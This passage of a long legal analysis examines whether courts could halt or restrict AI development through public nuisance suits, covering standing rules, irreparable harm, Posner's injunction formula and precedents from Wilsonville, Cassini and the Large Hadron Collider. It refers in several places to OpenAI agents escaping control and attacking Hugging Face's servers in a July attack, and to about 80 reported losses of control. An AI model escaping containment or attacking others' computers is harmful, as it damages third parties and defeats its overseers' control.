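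New Mexico's judgment followed two full trials, so these delays do not show how fast a judge could act on an emergency motion. Winning also took a great deal of evidence. The trial transcript ran to more than 21,000 pages, and the state relied heavily on Meta's internal documents, including a 2020 presentation about the vulnerability of the teenage brain. A plaintiff who asks for an order in the first weeks of a case will usually have no such documents, and California says OpenAI has withheld many of the documents it wants.

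### The ruling that would settle the question

Each state has its own nuisance law, so no single decision can settle the question nationwide. If New Mexico's highest court upheld Biedscheid's judgment, judges in other states could cite the decision but would not have to follow it. A U.S. Supreme Court ruling on Section 230 would bind courts everywhere, but the Section 230 defense hardly affects claims about a company's own tests.

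The decisive ruling for the two San Francisco suits would come from the Supreme Court of California, on whether section 3479 of the Civil Code covers AI development that endangers other people's computers. That ruling could come well before a trial. If OpenAI files a demurrer and the trial judge dismisses the nuisance claim, the state can appeal once judgment is entered. If the judge lets the claim proceed, OpenAI can immediately ask a higher court to intervene, though that court may decline. To settle the matter, the justices would also have to say how likely a future harm must be before a judge may forbid it. California's older cases conflict on this point.

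## Who may ask a court for an order

An AI developer can argue that the plaintiff has no right to bring a nuisance suit, which could end the case before a judge considers whether building AI is a nuisance. This argument is weak against a state but strong against almost any other plaintiff. It matters most for the freeze on more capable models, because only the four nonprofits have asked for one.

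### The special injury rule

In the 1530s an English judge, Anthony Fitzherbert, discussed a man who digs a trench across a highway. Everyone who has to take another route suffers the same inconvenience, and under the traditional rule only the Crown could act on it. But Fitzherbert thought a rider who falls into the trench at night could sue, because the rider has suffered more than that shared inconvenience.

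Under section 821C of the second Restatement of Torts, a private plaintiff can recover damages for a public nuisance only if their harm differs in kind from that of other people who use the same public right. A plaintiff seeking an injunction can instead sue as a representative of the public where the law allows it, as in a citizen suit or class action. California's nuisance statute has no such exception. Section 3493 of the Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise."

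The special injury rule protects a defendant from thousands of suits over one blocked road, and it leaves officials to decide when to enforce a right that belongs to everyone. But it has a strange result for the worst dangers, because a model that could kill everyone threatens every person with the same injury, so nobody has the special injury the rule requires.

*Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Assn. v. County of Orange* (1994) shows the problem on a smaller scale. Property owners beside an airport's fuel tanks sued because they feared an explosion. A California appeal court rejected the nuisance claim, partly because other people near the tanks faced the same danger.

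### Attorneys general

A state does not need to show a special injury, because it sues on behalf of the public, whose right is at stake. California's Attorney General gets this power from the nuisance statutes and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

In federal court, a state can sue to protect its people under a doctrine called *parens patriae*. The leading case is *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), in which Puerto Rico accused Virginia apple growers of turning away Puerto Rican workers in favor of foreign ones. The U.S. Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue, even though fewer than 800 temporary jobs were at stake in a population of about three million, because a state has its own interest in its residents' health and economic well-being. A state can't sue merely on behalf of particular people. It must allege harm to a substantial part of its population, which can include indirect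 effects.

A state can also sue over a harm that the whole world shares. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had standing because rising seas were taking its coastal land, and said that states deserve "special solicitude" when judges apply the standing rules. Courts have since been less willing to find standing when states sue the federal government, but their reasons have less force when a state sues a private company.

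California and Florida will therefore almost certainly have standing against OpenAI. But an attorney general does not have to sue, and if one declines, the special injury rule leaves most residents with no nuisance claim of their own.

### Cities and counties

A city attorney or county counsel in California can sue in the name of the people to abate a nuisance, but only in a place "in which the nuisance exists." That requirement is easy to apply to a polluted creek but harder to apply to an AI company. In a suit against OpenAI, San Francisco could argue that the nuisance exists there because the company makes its testing decisions in the city. Another city would probably have to show that AI agents had attacked, or at least threatened, computers within its borders.

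In the leading case, the 2006 lead paint decision, the appeal court let local governments seek abatement on behalf of the people, but did not let them use public nuisance to recover damages for themselves. A city could therefore probably get an order requiring a developer to secure its testing, but would need another claim to recover the cost of repairing the city's own network. The UCL is more restrictive about who may sue. Among city attorneys, mainly those of San Francisco and the largest cities can use it without a district attorney's consent.

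### School districts

A school district that sues a company over the district's own expenses has to connect them to the company's conduct, even though the district is a public body. In the social media cases, Judge Kuhl rejected that connection and Judge Gonzalez Rogers mostly accepted it. A district that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on students would face the same disagreement.

A school district would have a much harder time asking a judge to restrict the training of new models, since training a model does not by itself cost a school anything. But if escaped agents had attacked the district's own computers, its loss would be direct, and its claim would be about as good as Hugging Face's.

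### Injured users and hacked companies

A physical injury usually counts as special, even if many others were also injured. In *Birke v. Oakwood Worldwide* (2009), a California appeal court let a five-year-old girl with asthma sue over tobacco smoke in the outdoor areas of her apartment complex. The landlord argued that every resident breathed the same smoke, but the court held that her illness was enough. By the same reasoning, a person who came to harm after ChatGPT encouraged it could meet the special injury requirement.

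Getting an order is harder than getting damages. Los Angeles police choked a driver, Adolph Lyons, during a traffic stop. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he could not seek an injunction against chokeholds in federal court because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death can seek compensation, but they would have similar trouble showing that the chatbot threatens them in the future.

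A hacked company is better placed to seek an order. Hugging Face can argue that its injury was special because its own servers were attacked, and that another is likely because it remains online. But any order it sought would probably address how OpenAI contains its agents rather than how capable the next model is allowed to be.

A user can also try to sue under the UCL. Since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice at issue. The loss can be tiny. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people who bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." had standing even though the locks worked. A person who paid for ChatGPT because of a false promise about safety could make the same argument. But that loss comes from the promise, not from the way OpenAI trains its models, so it would mainly support an order against the promise.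 Someone who used the free version would not have lost money.

### Advocacy groups and diverted resources

The nonprofits cannot rely on their members' losses, because Proposition 64 ended UCL suits on that basis. According to ABC News, they say instead that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers from each company's models.

The Supreme Court of California accepted this kind of injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023). Aetna, an insurer, had adopted a policy to discourage doctors in its network from referring patients outside it. The California Medical Association thought the policy interfered with medical judgment. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours advising doctors, publishing a three-page guide, dealing with Aetna and asking regulators to step in. Justice Evans wrote that salaried time has economic value,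 so an organization loses something when it has to use that time to resist an unfair practice.

The decision has limits that matter for the AI case:

- The group must have had a genuine mission before the dispute began.
- The practice must threaten that mission.
- Time spent on the lawsuit, or on preparing for it, does not count.

Business groups had warned that anyone could found an organization, write a few letters and sue. Evans answered that such a group would struggle to prove it had a real purpose other than litigation. The medical association was founded in 1856 and had opposed Aetna's policy for about two years before it sued.

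Public Citizen, founded in 1971, should easily prove that it has a mission of its own. The Alliance for Secure AI is much younger, but its work concerns the danger at issue. The companies' better argument is that the nonprofits chose to campaign about AI and would have spent the money on some campaign anyway. Aetna made a similar argument and lost, because the association's reaction was foreseeable. Evans also approved an earlier ruling for an animal welfare group whose staff had spent months urging officials to enforce a ban on foie gras. Work to persuade officials can therefore count, although the court did not say whether lobbying on abstract issues would be enough alone.

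Under this decision, the nonprofits will probably have standing against each defendant if their records show that they redirected staff because of what that defendant did. This will be easier to show for OpenAI, whose agents carried out the July attack, than for SpaceX. If only one of the four nonprofits has standing, the case can continue with that group as the plaintiff. A private plaintiff with UCL standing can also seek an order that mainly benefits the public.

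The special injury rule may not apply to the nonprofits, because they sued only under the UCL and borrow public nuisance from the Civil Code. Under the reasoning of the grocery case about cigarettes, they must have lost money but do not need a special injury. The companies can answer that the rule, found in section 3493, is part of nuisance law, and that the nonprofits should not escape it by giving the claim another name. The nonprofits have the stronger argument, because the UCL has its own rule about who may sue. But the cigarette case was decided before Proposition 64 and did not involve section 3493.

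### The narrower federal rule

One year after the Aetna decision, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) rejected a similar theory in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Four anti-abortion medical associations had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. They said the rules had forced them to conduct studies, draft petitions and neglect other work. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous court that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes.

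Both courts were interpreting *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a landlord lied to a housing group's Black employees about which apartments were available. Evans relied on the many federal decisions that had read *Havens* to cover diverted resources. Kavanaugh read it much more narrowly, as a case about a group that ran a counseling service and a landlord whose lies interfered directly with that service. The U.S. Supreme Court called *Havens* "an unusual case" and left it in place, but it now offers little help to a group whose main work is advocacy. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, slightly overstated the change when it described the court as having abandoned *Havens*.

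In federal court, the nonprofits would probably need evidence that AI systems had disrupted their own services, for example by breaking into their computers. Arguing that nobody else will ask for a freeze would not help them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected what it called the "if not us, who?" argument and said that some questions belong to the democratic process.

The companies can cite the 2024 decision in a San Francisco court too, because Proposition 64 declared an intent to limit suits to people injured under the federal Constitution's standing requirements, and federal courts now read those requirements more strictly. But the Aetna decision interprets a California statute, so a trial judge has to follow it unless the Supreme Court of California overrules it.

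### Ordinary citizens and injuries that have not happened

A San Francisco resident who fears the next AI model has no obvious way to sue in state court. Section 3493 requires a special injury for a nuisance claim, and the UCL requires lost money or property, so fear alone is not enough under either. Some federal hazard statutes let any person sue, but none clearly covers AI development.

In federal court, Article III of the Constitution requires an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. Four decisions explain how this applies to the future:

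- In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), two women said that American-funded projects abroad threatened endangered animals they hoped to see again. The court held that an intention to return "some day" was not an imminent injury.
- In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls to foreign contacts. The court required harm that was "certainly impending," and did not count the money they had spent to avoid surveillance.
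- In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a political group feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false campaign statements. The court let it sue, and confirmed that a "substantial risk" of harm can be enough.
- In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to businesses, and the other 6,332 could not collect damages for the risk that it might have done so. But the court said that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can seek an injunction to prevent it.

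The last two decisions are the most useful to someone who wants to stop an AI model. The courts did not say in any of these decisions how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

### How a risk of 1 in 200,000 was enough

In 2006, a federal appeals court came close to setting a numerical threshold for how much risk a plaintiff must face to sue. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had challenged a rule that allowed more production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The damage would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. NRDC's expert expected the rule to lead to more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers.

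The court first dismissed the case because it thought each member's yearly risk was trivial. It changed its mind after the government's own expert explained that lifetime risk was the better measure. Judge Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, put a member's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000 on the agency's figures and 1 in 200,000 on the industry's. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the expected number of cases among them was:

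- 500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5 on the industry's figures;
- 500,000 ÷ 129,000 = 3.9 on the agency's figures.

Judge Randolph inferred that the rule would cause two to four of NRDC's members to develop cancer, and held that this was enough to give NRDC standing. NRDC then lost on the merits.

The inference works because each member's risk of cancer is largely independent of the others'. If the risks are fully independent, the chance that at least one of 500,000 members gets cancer is about 92 percent on the industry's figures and 98 percent on the agency's, though nobody can identify the victim in advance.

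Later decisions have made this reasoning less secure. In 2007 the same court, the D.C. Circuit, considered Public Citizen's challenge to a federal tire safety standard. Public Citizen, now one of the nonprofits suing the AI companies, argued that the standard increased the risk to its 130,000 members on the road. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, asked for more evidence that the rule substantially increased the risk and that the resulting risk was substantial. The court dismissed the claim the following year.

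In 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, a dispute over timber sales in national forests. The dissenters thought it very likely that some of the Sierra Club's more than 700,000 members would visit the affected land. The majority held that a group must identify a member who would suffer harm, and that a statistical likelihood was not enough. The law professor Bradford Mank examined what this means for the methyl bromide decision in a 2011 paper also titled *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*. He had earlier argued that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test. Every NRDC member was exposed to the extra radiation, so the group could have named any of them. The two decisions can therefore be reconciled, but only if one member's own small risk counts as an injury regardless of the group's size.

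### Why a shared catastrophe does not fit

Suppose a new AI model has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths among 500,000 members is 5,000, more than a thousand times the expected number of cancers in the methyl bromide case. But there is a 99 percent chance that no member dies. The members either all die or all survive, so a group of half a million is no more likely to contain a victim than a group of one.

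The result therefore depends on which risk a court measures. If it requires near certainty that somebody will be harmed, the NRDC succeeds with a 92 percent chance and the catastrophe plaintiff fails with a 1 percent chance. The catastrophe plaintiff has the stronger claim if the court measures the danger to one person, because a 1 percent chance of death is 1,290 times the agency's estimate of the chance of a nonfatal cancer.

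The second question seems the right one, because standing is meant to test a person's own stake. It would be strange if someone's right to sue over radiation depended on how many other people had joined the same group. Randolph did not choose between the two questions, and he expressed no opinion on whether courts should use numbers at all.

A plaintiff who won that argument would still need evidence for the 1 percent figure. In the methyl bromide case, both sides relied on the same quantitative model of ozone loss and skin cancer. No comparable model exists for an AI catastrophe. A court could dismiss Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate as speculation, as the Ninth Circuit did with the fears behind a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider.

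The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) that people can sue over a concrete injury even if many others share it. That holding weakens another objection the companies would raise, that the danger is a generalized grievance, meaning a complaint that a plaintiff shares with the whole public. A person's own death is a concrete injury, however many others die.

### What happens when a case moves to federal court

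Article III's limits on who may sue apply only in federal court, so a plaintiff who cannot seek an order there may still be able to seek one in a state court such as San Francisco Superior Court.

| Plaintiff seeking an order | California court | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| City or county | Yes, over a nuisance within its borders | Yes, if it shows harm to its own property or finances |
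| School district | Doubtful if the harm is to students | Possible, on Gonzalez Rogers's approach |
| Injured user | Yes, if the harm is special and likely to recur | Yes, if the harm is likely to recur |
| Advocacy group | Probably, if it diverted resources before preparing to sue | Probably not, unless the defendant disrupted its services |
| Ordinary citizen | No | Probably not |

If a group without standing files its case in federal court, the judge will dismiss it. If the group files in state court and the company moves the case to federal court, federal law requires the judge to send it back, because a federal court lacks jurisdiction when the group lacks standing. The company has the burden of showing that the case belongs in federal court. So if the AI companies found a way to move the nonprofits' suit, they would first have to argue that the nonprofits had suffered a real injury.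 If they failed, the case would return to a state judge who applies the Aetna decision.

Moving a case to federal court can still defeat the request for an order. Federal judges assess standing separately for each remedy, so a user who sues OpenAI for damages and an injunction might keep the damages claim but lose the request for an injunction because of *Lyons*. The Ninth Circuit recognized in *Lee v. American National Insurance* (2001) that a plaintiff with a good UCL claim under state law may be unable to pursue it in federal court for lack of an injury. The plaintiff might then have to start again in state court while the developer continues to train and release models.

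Even an unsuccessful attempt to move a case to federal court causes delay, because the state court must stop work until the case comes back. In Florida's suit, that took about two months. When a group asks for an emergency order, the emergency could be over before the state court can rule.

### What would settle the question

The Supreme Court of California would have to decide whether the Aetna decision survives the narrower federal reading of *Havens*, and whether a private plaintiff who uses the UCL to enforce nuisance law must show a special injury. The nonprofits' suit raises both questions. Their claim that they diverted resources may well survive a demurrer, but they would need staff records to prove it in order to win a preliminary injunction.

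The legislature could settle the matter sooner by specifying who may sue over a dangerous AI model, as Congress did for hazardous waste. Federal courts have not settled whether a small chance that a model will kill everyone is a "substantial risk" to each person, and only the U.S. Supreme Court can settle that for the whole country. Until then, a plaintiff who wants a freeze has good reason to stay in state court, and an attorney general is the safest plaintiff.

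## Whether a small chance of catastrophe is irreparable harm

If an AI model killed everyone, the harm would be irreparable, because nobody would be left to receive damages. But to get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a plaintiff must also show that irreparable harm is likely before the trial ends, and few people who fear an AI catastrophe expect one that soon. Even a plaintiff with standing may therefore lose because the catastrophe is too improbable.

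A disaster far short of extinction could also be irreparable. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a contract dispute over surgical staplers, Judge Richard Posner held that a distributor's losses were irreparable mainly because the supplier was insolvent and could not have paid damages. The same reasoning would cover any AI accident that cost more than the developer owned. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic incident. The warning is good evidence that damages could exceed what a developer can pay, though it is not evidence of how likely such an incident is.

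### What "likely" rules out

In *Winter*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the "possibility" test because an injunction is an extraordinary remedy. *Supreme Court Clarifies Preliminary Injunction Standard* (FDA Law Blog, 2008) quotes the court as saying that a judge may grant one only "upon a clear showing" that the plaintiff is entitled to it. The justices did not give a percentage for "likely," which usually means more probable than not. A judge might stretch the word to cover a one in three chance, but is very unlikely to stretch it to one in a hundred.

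Some lower courts had used a sliding scale, letting a strong legal case make up for weaker evidence of harm. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her *Winter* dissent that the Supreme Court had never rejected that approach and that she did not think it was doing so in that case. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, kept part of the scale in 2011. A plaintiff there who raises serious legal questions can still get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favor, but it must always show that irreparable harm is likely.

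A plaintiff could try to avoid the problem by calling the risk itself the harm. On this argument, a model with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone already injures people, because they have to live with the danger. But a lawyer can redescribe any possible injury this way, including the injuries to whales in *Winter*. A judge who accepted the argument would in effect restore the test that the Supreme Court rejected.

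The two San Francisco suits are in state court, where *Winter* does not apply. A strong legal case there can make up for weaker evidence of harm, and vice versa, so plaintiffs have more room to rely on a small chance of very great harm. But in *Korean Philadelphia Presbyterian Church v. California Presbytery* (2000), a California appeals court said that a judge needs actual evidence of a realistic prospect that the defendant will do what the plaintiff fears.

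### Posner's formula

Posner suggested a way to weigh these factors together. A judge who rules before trial can make two kinds of mistake: refusing an order to a plaintiff who deserves one, or granting an order to a plaintiff who does not. Posner thought the judge should choose the ruling with the lower expected cost of error, and so grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The judge can add harms to other people on either side.

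P is not the chance of a catastrophe. That chance belongs inside Hp, in the same way that a 1 percent chance of losing $100 is, on average, a loss of $1. If the order has a chance *r* of preventing a catastrophe that would cost C, then Hp is *r* × C. The judge should grant the order if

*r* > (1 − P) × Hd ÷ (P × C)

Suppose the nonprofits asked for a one-month pause in training a new model. All the figures here are invented:

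- The nonprofits have a 30 percent chance of winning at trial, so P is 0.3.
- The pause would cost the developer $2 billion.
- The catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, which is a million deaths at $10 million each.

The right-hand side is then (0.7 × $2 billion) ÷ (0.3 × $10 trillion), or about 0.00047. The pause is justified if it has more than about a 1 in 2,100 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A federal judge applying *Winter* would still refuse it, because a harm with a probability of 1 in 2,100 is far from likely.

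The answer moves a great deal with the figures:

| Change to the example | Chance of preventing the catastrophe that would justify the pause |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 2,100 |
| The nonprofits have a 10 percent chance of winning | 1 in 560 |
| The nonprofits have a 60 percent chance of winning | 1 in 7,500 |
| The pause costs $20 billion | 1 in 210 |
| The pause also delays a medicine that would have saved 1,000 lives | 1 in 360 |
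| The catastrophe kills all 8 billion people | 1 in 17 million |

The hardest figure to estimate is *r*, because it measures only the danger that the pause would prevent, which may be much smaller than the total danger. The pause might reduce the danger substantially if engineers spent the month building better safeguards, but it might only postpone the danger by a month if the developer waited and then resumed the same work.

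Posner called the formula a summary of the familiar factors rather than a new legal standard, and did not want to force judges to use numbers. Judge Luther Swygert dissented, objecting that it reduced a flexible body of law to mathematics. California judges do not have to use the formula, and *Winter* now limits federal judges' use of it. The formula is useful in an AI case because it separates the chance of winning, the chance of disaster and the difference an order would make, which people easily confuse.

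### Whether any imagined disaster could win

The last row of the table is also the best argument against the formula. A plaintiff who predicts extinction needs to show only a 1 in 17 million chance that the order would prevent it, and no expert can tell a danger of that size from one a thousand times smaller. Anyone who describes a vivid enough catastrophe could therefore halt a vaccine or a physics experiment. A company could also argue that a pause would let a reckless rival take the lead and cause the extinction instead. With an enormous loss on both sides, the result would depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

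Posner's formula keeps out some weak claims, because a plaintiff with a fanciful theory will probably lose at trial, which makes P low. If P were 1 in 1,000, the pause in the example would need about a 1 in 5 chance of preventing the catastrophe to justify an order. But a low P also keeps out serious claims, because P depends on what the plaintiff would have to prove at trial. If the law forbids only future harms that are highly probable, a plaintiff with excellent evidence of a 1 in 2,100 risk has almost no chance of winning, and a judge who adopted the formula would still refuse the pause. The law of anticipatory nuisance therefore matters as much as the test for emergency orders.

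A better safeguard is for the judge to examine the evidence before doing any arithmetic. The plaintiff should have to explain how the disaster would happen and support each step with experiments, data or past events. An expert's unsupported number would not be enough. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude speculative expert opinions. That rule would block most claims about imagined disasters, though it could also block claims about a real danger too new to have produced much data.

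### The Wilsonville landfill

In 1977 SCA Services began burying hazardous chemicals at a site partly inside the village of Wilsonville, Illinois, above an abandoned coal mine. The waste included PCBs, cyanide, arsenic and mercury, most of it in steel drums. The village, the county and the state attorney general sued that spring. After a 104-day trial, a judge ordered the company to stop operating the landfill, dig up the waste and restore the land. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981).

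The company argued that the intermediate appeal court, which had also upheld the order, had looked only at how bad an accident would be and not at how likely it was. The state's highest court agreed that likelihood matters. It used the test that New Mexico also applies, under which a judge may forbid an activity that is "highly probable" to lead to a nuisance. It then found that the evidence met this test:

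- A mining expert testified that the ground under the landfill would sink and crack. On a nearby farm, he had poured green dye into a crack, and it reached a trench about ten feet away within 25 minutes.
- An engineer hired by the company had found soil near the trenches roughly ten times more permeable than the state recommended.
- Two scientists testified that the buried chemicals could react and cause fires, explosions or poisonous gas.

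In the court's summary, the scientists thought an explosion was "entirely possible," though they did not claim it was certain. The waste could also escape by seeping through the soil, through cracks in sinking ground, or when water filled the trenches and overflowed. Several moderate risks can add up to a large one. If each of these four events had an independent 40 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 87 percent. A plaintiff in an AI case could combine the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control in the same way, with evidence for each.

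SCA had permits from the state's environmental agency, but the court gave them little weight because the agency had relied on inaccurate data from the company. A judge could treat a developer's safety report the same way if later incidents contradicted it.

The Wilsonville case is more useful to California than to the nonprofits. The waste there was already in the ground, and spills and fumes were already disturbing the residents, so only the worst damage lay in the future. California can similarly point to an attack that has happened and a practice that may continue, while the nonprofits want to stop models that nobody has built.

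Justice Ryan agreed with the result but proposed a more flexible rule for very dangerous activities. According to LexPlug's *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc*, a summary for law students, Ryan would have required a lower probability of harm when the possible harm was more severe. A judge could then stop a potentially catastrophic activity even if the catastrophe was not highly probable. The Illinois Appellate Court had also reasoned that a judge should be slower to dismiss a danger as remote when the harm would be serious.

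Ryan's rule resembles Posner's formula without the numbers and shares its weakness of setting no minimum probability. It is not binding, because no majority adopted it. Smith (2005), in *Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance*, recommended something similar, arguing that courts use anticipatory nuisance too little because they usually demand reasonable certainty or high probability. At the time, only Alabama and Georgia had statutes that let judges restrain an activity before it became a nuisance. California's precedents conflict, so its judges have some room to adopt Ryan's approach, but a trial judge who did so could expect an appeal.

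### Plutonium, black holes and alfalfa

In October 1997 NASA was about to launch Cassini, a Saturn probe powered by 72.3 pounds of plutonium. The Hawaii County Green Party and a Florida peace group feared that an accident during the launch or the probe's flyby of Earth two years later would spread plutonium through the atmosphere. They sued six days before the planned launch, seeking a ten-day delay.

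In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), Judge David Ezra refused to delay the launch on two main grounds. The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, the statute used in *Heckler*. The Act required NASA to study the dangers but not to avoid them, and Ezra found that NASA had studied them carefully. He also found that a delay would do more harm than the plaintiffs could show they faced. NASA estimated the risk of cancer deaths at 1 in 100,000 from an accident on the launch pad and 1 in a million from an accidental re-entry. Each day of delay would cost NASA $1 million and the Air Force up to $100,000, and the fueled rocket might leak while it waited.

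The plaintiffs lost even though the Ninth Circuit was still using its full sliding scale, an easier test than the one in *Winter*. They would probably have lost under Posner's formula too. The ten-day delay would have cost about $11 million. Even if the plaintiffs had a 50 percent chance of winning and the delay removed the whole danger, a 1 in 100,000 risk of an accident would have justified that cost only if the accident did more than $1.1 trillion in damage.

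Their best argument was that NASA's figures might be wrong, since the agency had badly underestimated the danger to the space shuttle before *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, but the program lost 2 in 135 flights. When experts estimate a tiny risk, the chance that they are mistaken can be far larger than the risk they calculated. Ezra declined to second-guess NASA's expertise on such a general ground.

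Ezra took a specific failure more seriously. While he was considering the case, a grand jury issued an indictment over substandard parts that a supplier had sold for the rocket and the probe. NASA showed that it had spent two years testing the parts and replacing the bad ones. Ezra wrote that "this would be a different case" if NASA had been unable to show that the launch was safe despite the substandard parts. Cassini launched safely on October 15.

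In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), without deciding whether the machine was dangerous. The environmental statute they sued under applies to major federal actions, and the United States had paid less than 10 percent of the construction cost and did not control the project. When Wagner appealed, the Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that he lacked standing, because his fear was speculative and an order against American agencies would not have stopped a European laboratory.

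In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson considered how a judge could have decided whether to stop the Large Hadron Collider. Johnson argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails because the loss of the planet outweighs everything else at almost any probability. Expert witnesses do not solve the problem, because a judge cannot check the physics and most people qualified to check it have a professional interest in the experiment. Johnson suggested that judges look instead at how the experts reached their conclusion, including whether the underlying theory was stable, whether the work contained errors and whether the experts had an interest in finding the experiment safe.

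These were fair questions about the Large Hadron Collider. In 1999, physicists reviewing a smaller American collider had said it could not produce black holes. Newer theories suggested that the larger one might, so its safety reports came to rely on other arguments, including that tiny black holes would evaporate and that cosmic rays have struck dense stars for billions of years without destroying them. The cosmic-ray argument is strong, and a safety argument can change for good reasons, but a judge would want to know why this one had changed.

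*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) concerned a less dramatic but better-documented danger. The Department of Agriculture had lifted its restrictions on alfalfa engineered to survive a weedkiller, without preparing a full environmental study. Other alfalfa growers sued, fearing that bees would carry the gene into their crops. A trial judge reinstated the restrictions and also banned nearly all new planting until the department finished the study. The Supreme Court agreed that the growers faced a substantial enough risk to sue, but lifted the ban because it was too broad. The department might have allowed planting only far from other growers' fields, and the growers had not shown that such limited planting would harm them. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the trial judge could reasonably stop the planting until someone showed that growers could keep the gene from spreading.

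These defeats do limited damage to the AI plaintiffs' case because all three groups sued under a statute about studying risks, while nuisance law deals with the risky conduct itself. The collider case also failed because the American defendants did not control the machine, whereas OpenAI controls its own tests. *Geertson* is the most troubling of the three for the AI plaintiffs, because a judge has little reason to freeze development if secure testing would prevent the harm they can prove.

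### How the evidence about AI differs

NASA and the physicists said their projects were safe, but several AI developers have said theirs might be catastrophic. Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, though some of these statements are weaker evidence than others. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits quote Sam Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world," and that there would be great companies in the meantime. A judge would struggle to decide how seriously Altman meant it.

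Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate is more useful, though a judge would have to make several assumptions to use it in a formula. If it meant a 25 percent chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years, the risk would be about 1 in 480 each month, well above the 1 in 2,100 in the example. If one developer were responsible for a fifth of that risk, its share would be 1 in 2,400, just below that level. The estimate is evidence that the danger deserves a hearing, but it is too rough to show that a particular month of training is too dangerous when the result is this close.

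Recorded incidents are stronger evidence, though mainly of a smaller harm. Suppose the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI reported to California all happened in one year, and one was as serious as the July attack. If that rate continued, another attack that serious would have an 8 percent chance of happening in any one month. Over 32 months, the time New Mexico took to win its judgment against Meta, the chance would be about 93 percent, which a judge could fairly call likely. A catastrophe with a monthly risk of 1 in 2,100 would have only a 1.5 percent chance of happening in the same period. OpenAI could answer that its newer safeguards have lowered the rate of attacks, so the state would need evidence about OpenAI's current tests.

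Plaintiffs face a difficulty because money may be able to repair the harm they can show to be likely. For example, OpenAI could pay Hugging Face for repairs and lost business. A state that wants an order should therefore concentrate on harms that money can't repair, such as the leak of private health records or deaths caused by an attack that disables a hospital. California may also be able to use the *IT Corp.* presumption of public harm.

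Expert opinion is much more divided about AI than it was about the collider. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with a record of accurate predictions gave 0.38 percent. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, and they predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

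None of these estimates would satisfy *Winter*, but even the lowest, the skeptics' 0.38 percent, could be enough under Posner's formula. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, it is about 1 in 250,000 each month, far above the 1 in 17 million needed when the loss is all of humanity. The formula would therefore favor a pause if it removed a month of risk. But the result depends almost entirely on the value placed on the loss, which is a reason for a judge to be suspicious of the formula when extinction is the alleged harm.

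Johnson's approach looks more promising, and a judge could apply it more easily to AI than to particle physics. The judge can find out, without understanding how a model works, whether a developer's safety assessment anticipated the July attack, whether the company ignored employees who disagreed with it, and whether the evaluators depended on the company for money or access. Unfavorable findings would justify giving the company's reassurances less weight, though they would not prove that a catastrophe is coming.

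### Evidence that would meet each test

| Test | To stop another attack by escaped agents | To prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
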